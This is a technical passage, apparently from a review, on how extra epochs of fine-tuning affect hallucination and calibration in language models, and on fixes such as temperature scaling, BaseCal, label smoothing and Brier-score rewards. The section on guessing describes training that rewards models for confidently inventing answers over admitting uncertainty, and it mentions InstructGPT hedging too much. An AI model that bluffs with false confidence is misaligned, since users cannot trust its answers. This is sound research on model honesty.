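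In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an ordinary instruction dataset a model doesn't know. They broke 3,468 OpenAssistant answers into separate claims and asked the Qwen 3 4B base model five questions about each claim that required knowledge. About a fifth of these claims were not reliably known to the model by their test. They had another language model rewrite the answers without those claims, or replace an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

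They then asked models trained on the original and rewritten answers for biographies of 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. Most of the improvement came from the rewritten version declining to write about obscure people. Almost every refusal involved a person about whom the ordinary model had made things up. In another test, however, the rewritten version also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

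A simpler remedy, FLAME, did not work as well. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that unfamiliar text in SFT can encourage hallucination, and note that training on more factual answers does not necessarily make a model more factual. Their method therefore trains the model on answers generated by the base model, in the hope that these contain only what it knows. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on both tests of factual accuracy, scoring 34.0% against 36.0% on biographies. A base model can also make things up, and training on its errors may reinforce them.

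These experiments varied the content of the training answers, not the length of training, so they show that the problem exists in realistic data but not how fast it grows with each epoch. Some developers already try to avoid the problem. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta aligned Llama 3's instruction examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### InstructGPT after sixteen epochs

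OpenAI's SFT model is the best-documented case of deliberate training past the likelihood optimum. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also reports how often each one invented facts in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

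| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT, 16 epochs | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (175B models) | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers (175B models) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Answers with invented facts (all sizes) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

By these measures, sixteen epochs of SFT did not make the model less truthful than the base model. The SFT model invented facts about a fifth as often as GPT-3 and less than half as often as the finished InstructGPT, whose rate the paper elsewhere gives as slightly higher, at 21%. On TruthfulQA, it gave far fewer false answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the improvement came from true but uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment". The smallest SFT model (1.3 billion parameters) was barely more truthful than its base model, at 32.4% against 31.2%.

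The same model had become more certain in at least one respect. Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentence pairs that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic reporting that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. Average entropy was 0.735 bits for GPT-3 and 0.503 for the SFT model. If every pair had the same entropy, the probability of the favored pronoun would have risen from about 79% to 89%, although the sentences gave no evidence for either pronoun. InstructGPT, which began from a separate SFT model trained for two epochs, scored 0.737. The sixteen-epoch model was therefore more certain on this test and also invented fewer facts.

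OpenAI did not publish the same tests for a one-epoch checkpoint, so these results don't show whether the last fifteen epochs made the model more or less truthful. The low rate of invention may also reflect short answers, which leave less room for error. In discussing the SFT model's low toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues mention that its responses may have been very short. Summarizing a passage also requires sticking to a text in view, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tested recall from memory. The results do show that training far past the likelihood optimum doesn't always make a model less truthful than its base model.

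### Must a calibrated model make things up?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, in one sense, calibration requires a model to invent facts. To that extent, it is a poor safeguard for honesty. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. If a fifth of the statements in a model's training text report facts that appear there only once, then by a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of further statements from the same sources will report facts that never appear in the training text.

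A model that matches its sources must therefore devote about a fifth of its statements to facts it has not seen. It has no way to tell these from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them, so nearly all of those statements will be false. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, and under some assumptions about how facts are distributed,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

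where M is the monofact rate (here 0.2), F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19% of its statements. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum drops to about 4%.

Kalai and Vempala stress that this does not make hallucination inevitable. The bound gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent titles of books that its training text mentions many times. It also assumes a model that generates text with no prompt and no option to abstain.

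Their notion of calibration also differs from the one that matters most for honesty. It requires the model to make each kind of statement about as often as its sources do. People seldom write "I have no idea what she ate", so a model that wrote this often would count as miscalibrated, even if its confidence in the claims it did make perfectly matched how often they were true. A program that answered only from a checked list of facts and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and its confidence in each answer would be justified.

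*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers, argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It uses a weaker form of calibration that needs only one comparison, made over all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. The miscalibration δ is the gap between the total probability of these responses under the model and their total probability under the true distribution. If δ were not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, as with the remappings in the earlier theorems, so pretraining tends to remove the miscalibration. A model with a small δ must make errors when right responses are hard to tell from wrong ones.

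Overtrained SFT raises a model's held-out loss above its minimum, so this argument no longer implies that the model must make errors. But the model may not make fewer of them. For example, it may always give the same false birth year instead of varying among several.

### When guessing pays

The 2025 paper also explains why hallucinations persist after post-training. In Becker and colleagues' summary of the argument, common training methods and tests reward answering when unsure and penalize admitting uncertainty. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

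Kang and colleagues show that changing the score for abstaining changes whether a model guesses or abstains. They used reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was always at least as good, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher average score only if p was above 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar.

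SFT has no such score, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint reintroduces the same incentive. If the judges cannot check a birth year, they may prefer a confidently invented one to an honest omission. A reward model can have the same weakness. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which all the unfamiliar examples were correct answers, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were.

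Rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty can also teach it to hedge when it has no reason to. OpenAI told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

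## Can good samples and truthful probabilities be optimized together?

Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers to each question a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and these probabilities are calibrated. Sampling from the model will get 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the questions right, while always choosing the more probable answer will get 60% right. Training that rewards the quality of single samples therefore pushes the model's 0.6 toward 1, even though 0.6 is the truthful probability.

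The same holds for any number of possible answers. If the calibrated probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, sampling has an accuracy of p₁² + p₂² + …, which is never higher than the largest probability and can be almost 25 percentage points lower. Chen, Raventós and colleagues reach this result as the limit of a theorem about pass@N. A model with only one attempt does best by putting all its probability on the answer most likely to be right.

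One set of probabilities therefore can't both be truthful and produce the best single samples. But a developer can use one set to choose the answer and another to report confidence in it.

### Sharpening only when sampling

A weather forecaster can announce a 60% chance of rain, and a listener can take an umbrella every time. Likewise, a program can return the model's favored answer to every question and display "60%" beside it. If 60% of those answers are right, the displayed confidence is calibrated.

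Truthful probabilities are also useful when the number of attempts varies. With two possible answers and N attempts, the best odds of sampling the favored answer are its true odds raised to the power 1/(N − 1). Sampling at a temperature of N − 1 produces these odds, so one calibrated model can serve any number of attempts. If training has instead pushed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 both to nearly 1, no temperature can recover the difference between them.

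However, a language model writes one token at a time, and sharpening each token does not sharpen the whole answer. Mattei and Loureiro show how this can go wrong with a toy model that writes two tokens. The first token is either A, with a probability of 51%, or B, with 49%. After A, the two possible continuations have probabilities of 51% and 49%, while after B one continuation has a probability of 99%. The most likely complete answer starts with B and has a probability of 49%. Always choosing the most likely token instead produces an answer that starts with A and has a probability of only 26%.

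A safer method is to sample many answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and return the claim from the largest group, with that group's share as the confidence. This takes many times the compute of a single sample, and the gain in accuracy can be small. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on competition mathematics, and voting over 64 samples raised its accuracy only from 21.9% to 23.9%.

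Lowering an early checkpoint's temperature also can't replace further training that teaches the model to rank the right answer first, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. Changes in which answer ranks first are common in hyperfitted models.

If fine-tuning mainly improves the format of the answers, a prompt may do the same job. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of a response into two factors:

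P(response) = P(response, given the format) × P(format)

A model might start its answer with the letter of an option or with "Let's think step by step". Ideally, fine-tuning would change which format the model uses without changing its confidence in the options. He et al. found that putting five solved examples in a base model's prompt came close to this. The model adopted the examples' format, and its confidence in the options was well calibrated. SFT and preference training changed both the format and the confidence, which rose at each stage whether or not accuracy did.

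A developer who wants a later checkpoint's ranking must therefore either correct its confidence after training or change the training so that its confidence rises less.

### Fitting a temperature after training

The simplest correction is to fit a temperature T on held-out questions with known answers and recompute each probability as

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Mattei and Loureiro note that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, so someone who can see only a model's probabilities can still use it. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which answer ranks first. If a program uses the new probabilities only to report confidence, its answers stay the same.

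*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* used this correction as a baseline for four preference-trained models. On questions from the same sources as the fitting data, the correction lowered ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11. Results varied more on a different set of questions, where ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna 7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo 2 7B.

One temperature may not fit two tasks because a model can be equally confident on both but more accurate on one. Suppose it assigns 0.95 probability to every answer it chooses on two sets of two-option questions, and gets 90% right on the first set and 60% on the second. Matching confidence to accuracy requires a temperature of 1.3 on the first set and 7.3 on the second. Applying 7.3 to the first set lowers confidence to 0.60 while accuracy stays at 0.90, so the calibration error grows from 0.05 to 0.30.

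Tan and colleagues measured this effect with Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions. When they fitted a temperature on one set and applied it to another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than when they fitted and tested on the same set. A temperature of 2.5 worked across several tasks for the model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, but a developer can't assume that one temperature will work across tasks without testing it.

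### Reading confidence from the base model

Tan and colleagues' own method, BaseCal, needs no correct answers. The fine-tuned model writes the answer as usual. The program then feeds the question and the answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/n) × the sum over the n tokens of P_base(token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

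This requires keeping a second model and running it on every answer. A version that needs less compute trains a single linear layer to convert the fine-tuned model's last internal state into the one the base model would have had. The base model's output layer then turns the converted state into probabilities. Neither version changes the fine-tuned model's answer.

The table gives the average ECE over three post-trained models and five sets of questions:

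| Source of confidence | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's token probabilities | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuned model's stated confidence | 0.287 |
| BaseCal, linear layer | 0.186 |
| BaseCal, running the base model | 0.164 |
| Temperature fitted on labeled answers from the same set | 0.087 |

BaseCal more than halved the error of the token probabilities. It also worked after SFT alone. For the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 2, the linear layer lowered ECE on trivia questions from 0.163 to 0.058.

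Tan and colleagues emphasize that BaseCal transfers better than a fitted temperature, since its linear layer did as well on new sets of questions as on those used to train it. But the fitted temperature had a much lower error to begin with. On the four sets in the transfer test, Llama's ECE averaged 0.063 with a temperature fitted on the same set, so a temperature borrowed from another set would leave it at roughly 0.15, still below the linear layer's average of 0.20. BaseCal's clearer advantage is that it needs no labeled answers.

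BaseCal also assumes that the base model's probabilities are a good guide to whether an answer is correct. If SFT taught the model a company's new refund policy, the base model may assign a low probability to a correct description of it, because the policy wasn't in its training data. The base model may also assign low probabilities to a writing style that SFT introduced. Tan and colleagues tested mainly short factual answers, where style matters less, and leave long answers and complex reasoning to future work.

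### Limiting confidence during fine-tuning

Label smoothing changes the training target so that a model gains nothing by becoming ever more confident about memorized examples. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 on the right token, it asks for

1 − β + β/K for the right token, and β/K for every other token

where K is the size of the vocabulary and β is a small number, often 0.1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss on a memorized example is lowest when the right token has a probability of about 0.9, which puts its logit about 14 above the others. Widening the gap beyond that raises the loss.

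Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models with and without smoothing. These are the results on MMLU after training on the Tulu 3 instruction dataset:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
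| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all their comparisons, which covered three training sets and three tests, and never changed accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The reduction in ECE was smaller with some training sets, such as Alpaca, where Llama 3 8B's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.113 to 0.073.

Huang and colleagues also found that smoothing helped the smaller Llama 3 models, with one and three billion parameters, less. They argue that a model with a large vocabulary and small internal states can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. But Gemma 2 2B, which is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, was the most overconfident model in the table and improved the most. They attribute this to a cap on Gemma 2's logits, but a cap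 should limit confidence, so the explanation seems incomplete.

Smoothed log loss is not a proper scoring rule for the original probabilities. If a token is right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 63%. Smoothing works by using this bias to offset overconfidence, so it could make a model underconfident if training is too short to make it overconfident. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether smoothing preserves the quality of written answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) proposes smoothing for other languages too, after finding that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including some that were unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

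Direct coverage optimization, the loss that Chen and colleagues propose, limits confidence for a different purpose. It rewards the model for producing the right answer at least once in N attempts:

loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability of the right answer. Its gradient is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by

F = N(1 − p)^(N−1) p / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1, the factor is always 1, so the method is ordinary SFT. With N = 256, an example keeps 88% of its usual gradient when p is 0.001, 21% when p is 0.01, and almost none when p is 0.05. The model therefore stops training on an answer once 256 attempts would probably include it, and trains mostly on harder problems.

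Ousherovitch and Tewari derived the same factor from a more general method and tested it on another model. Both groups used competition mathematics problems and set N to 64:

| Model and training data | Loss | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, worked solutions, five epochs | Log loss | 9.9% | 60.9% |
| | Direct coverage | 7.8% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B, answers only | Log loss | 15.8% | 59.8% |
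| | Direct coverage | 13.5% | 67.6% |

In both cases the model lost about two points with a single attempt and gained three to eight points with 64 attempts. A developer who can check answers automatically may well accept that trade, but it makes the model worse for a user who reads only one answer.

Chen and colleagues show that direct coverage optimization prevents much of the rise in confidence that ordinary SFT causes. However, it preserves variety by making the model less confident than the evidence warrants. If one of two answers is right 70% of the time, the loss with N = 2 is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of about 62%, and with a large N the best figure is close to 50%. Neither group reports how the loss affects ECE.

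### Fine-tuning to restore calibration

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tries to repair a model's calibration with more fine-tuning. The researchers trained each of their four preference-trained models for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. Their basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, uses ordinary log loss on the letter of the right answer.

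A second, regularized version also trains the model to predict the text of the question, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. At each round, the program sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. It then trains the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in a version that had been through DPO:

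| Method | ECE, same datasets | Accuracy, same datasets | ECE, new dataset | Accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| Fitted temperature | 0.113 | 62.3% | 0.068 | 78.1% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.024 | 64.1% | 0.069 | 80.0% |
| Regularized version | 0.090 | 83.4% | 0.081 | 79.9% |

The basic method improved calibration without lowering accuracy. To check general quality, the researchers measured how often the model gave the higher probability to whichever of two responses people preferred. That rate rose slightly, from 73.0% to 74.6%. This check is indirect because a model can rank responses well and still write poor ones.

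The paper explains the results with two regimes. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy below a* is in the calibratable regime, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above a* is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable. By this account, the basic method keeps a model in the calibratable regime, while the regularized version raises accuracy enough to move it into the non-calibratable one.

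But the second regime does not describe a general limit, because a model's confidence can be corrected without changing its answers. Replacing its confidence in those answers with its accuracy on similar held-out questions makes its confidence right on average. For example, a model that gets 83% of questions right can always be calibrated by reporting 83%. The regularized version's higher ECE is therefore a result of that training run, and a separate correction afterwards could still lower it. Its extra accuracy was also narrow, since it did no better than the basic method on the new dataset.

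Ordinary log loss can repair calibration as well as damage it. This is the most useful finding for a developer concerned about SFT, and it fits the theory of proper losses described earlier. However, the experiment started from models that preference training had made overconfident, so it does not show that the method repairs damage from extra epochs.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use a similar name, Calibration Fine-Tuning, for a different kind of training, which teaches a model to produce random outputs with the frequencies a prompt asks for. A model that nearly always answers 97 when asked for a random number lacks this ability. They trained twelve models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width.

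The experiments used two kinds of target. The soft target gives the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, suppose the model should pick a whole number from 1 to 12 with equal probability and writes one digit at a time. Four of the twelve numbers start with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12. After the 1, the model should stop or add a 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. The hard target is a number drawn from the distribution, with a new draw each time, and the model is trained on it with ordinary log loss.

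Both versions typically reduced the error in the models' samples by a factor of two to four, including on types of distribution absent from training. Changing the original models' sampling temperature could not match this. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest original model beat its fine-tuned versions.

In the hard version, the model trained on every prompt 32 times without settling on one answer, because the training answer kept changing. Like Sheikh's experiment with varied solutions, this suggests that a developer who wants to train for many epochs could collect several good answers to each prompt and rotate them.

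Calibration Fine-Tuning had mixed effects on other abilities. When asked for things like a random city, eight of the twelve models gave a wider range of answers after either version of the training. But on a combined test of knowledge and reasoning, eight of the twelve original models scored higher than both of their fine-tuned versions. With soft targets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on this test, while Qwen3 14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The most consistent loss was in grade-school arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

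Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration from accurately estimating how likely an answer is to be right. A model could learn to simulate a fair die perfectly and still be overconfident about a poet's birth year.

### Rewarding truthful stated confidence

A model can also write its confidence as part of its answer. The conflict between good samples and truthful probabilities then disappears, because the model can always give its best answer and add, for example, that it is 60% sure.

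Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this behavior with reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

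p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the example with two answers, the expected reward is 0.36 for the favored answer with a stated confidence of 0.6, and at most 0.16 for the other. This reward therefore encourages both accuracy and truthful confidence. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, the expected reward for the favored answer is 0.6 whatever confidence the model states.

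Changing either part of the reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. With only the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average at best, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. If the point for correctness remains but log loss replaces the Brier score, the 60% answer earns at best 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, which is still less than 0. Log loss has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score works if its range is small enough relative to that reward.

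They trained Qwen2.5 7B, starting from the base model, on questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA). They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows the results on similar questions and the averages over six other tests:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
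|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination. The model trained on correctness alone gave right answers no higher confidence than wrong ones, while the model trained with the Brier term gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time.

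The comparison with the second row somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because that row's model was never trained to state its confidence. The third row is a fairer comparison, because it uses a second model trained on exactly this task. The combined reward still did better, without needing a second model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the model trained with the Brier term to skip that reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE was still 0.34.

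An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high. When sampled repeatedly, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a second experiment, on mathematics, SFT on 500 examples before the reinforcement learning improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT. The researchers suspect that SFT made the model forget some of what it knew. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and has the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as with its answer.

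This approach comes closest to combining good answers with truthful confidence, and it addresses honesty more directly than correcting token probabilities does. A guess at a poet's birth year is no longer a bluff if the answer includes "10% sure". The approach also avoids the problem Kalai and Vempala identified, because their proof does not concern stated confidence. But it requires questions with checkable answers, and nobody appears to have tested it on a model that many epochs of SFT had already made overconfident.

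### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who trains past the likelihood optimum can measure the effect of each extra epoch by recording validation loss, sample quality and ECE, then fitting a temperature and recording ECE again. Recording the Brier score after fitting also helps, because ECE does not detect a loss of discrimination.

The ECE should describe whole answers, so the program samples 50 answers to each of about 2,000 factual questions and uses the share in the largest group of matching answers as the confidence. If all 50 agree, that share is 1, and changing the temperature can't lower it. The program therefore adds one imaginary sample for "some other answer", which makes the share 50/51, or 0.98. It fits the temperature on half of the questions and calculates every score on the other half. With 1,000 test questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would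 still show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

The table adds invented calibration figures to three epochs of the invented run described earlier, and extends that run to an eighth epoch:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Answers rated as good | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after fitting | Brier score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (likelihood optimum) | 0.98 | 58% | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
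| 3 | 1.04 | 62% | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 66% | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 67% | 0.23 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Between epochs 2 and 3, validation loss rises but calibration does not change by more than chance would explain. The model has probably narrowed its wording, and the developer can use the epoch 3 model for its better answers without a detectable loss of calibration.

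By epoch 5 the model is clearly overconfident, but a single temperature adjustment corrects nearly all of the overconfidence. The Brier score is as good as at epoch 3, so the model still distinguishes its better answers from its worse ones. Epoch 5 is the best choice if a product can apply the correction wherever it uses the model's confidence, such as when deciding whether to send a question to a person. Otherwise, epoch 3 is safer.

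Epoch 8 gains one more point of quality, but its ECE is still 0.13 after scaling with a single temperature, and its Brier score is worse. The developer should reject this checkpoint unless the product makes no use of the model's confidence.

The developer should use the temperature of 1.9 only to calculate confidence, where it lowers 0.98 to 0.89. Using it to generate the answers would bring back many of the mistakes that the extra epochs removed. Before relying on it, the developer should also test it on a subject not used to fit it, such as medicine if the fitting questions were about history.

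None of these columns measures the confidence expressed in the model's answers. If the checkpoint from epoch 5 writes "certainly" before answers that are right 75% of the time, the fitted temperature leaves that word in place. The developer has to compare stated confidence with accuracy separately, and then either retrain how the model expresses confidence or display the corrected figure next to the answer.
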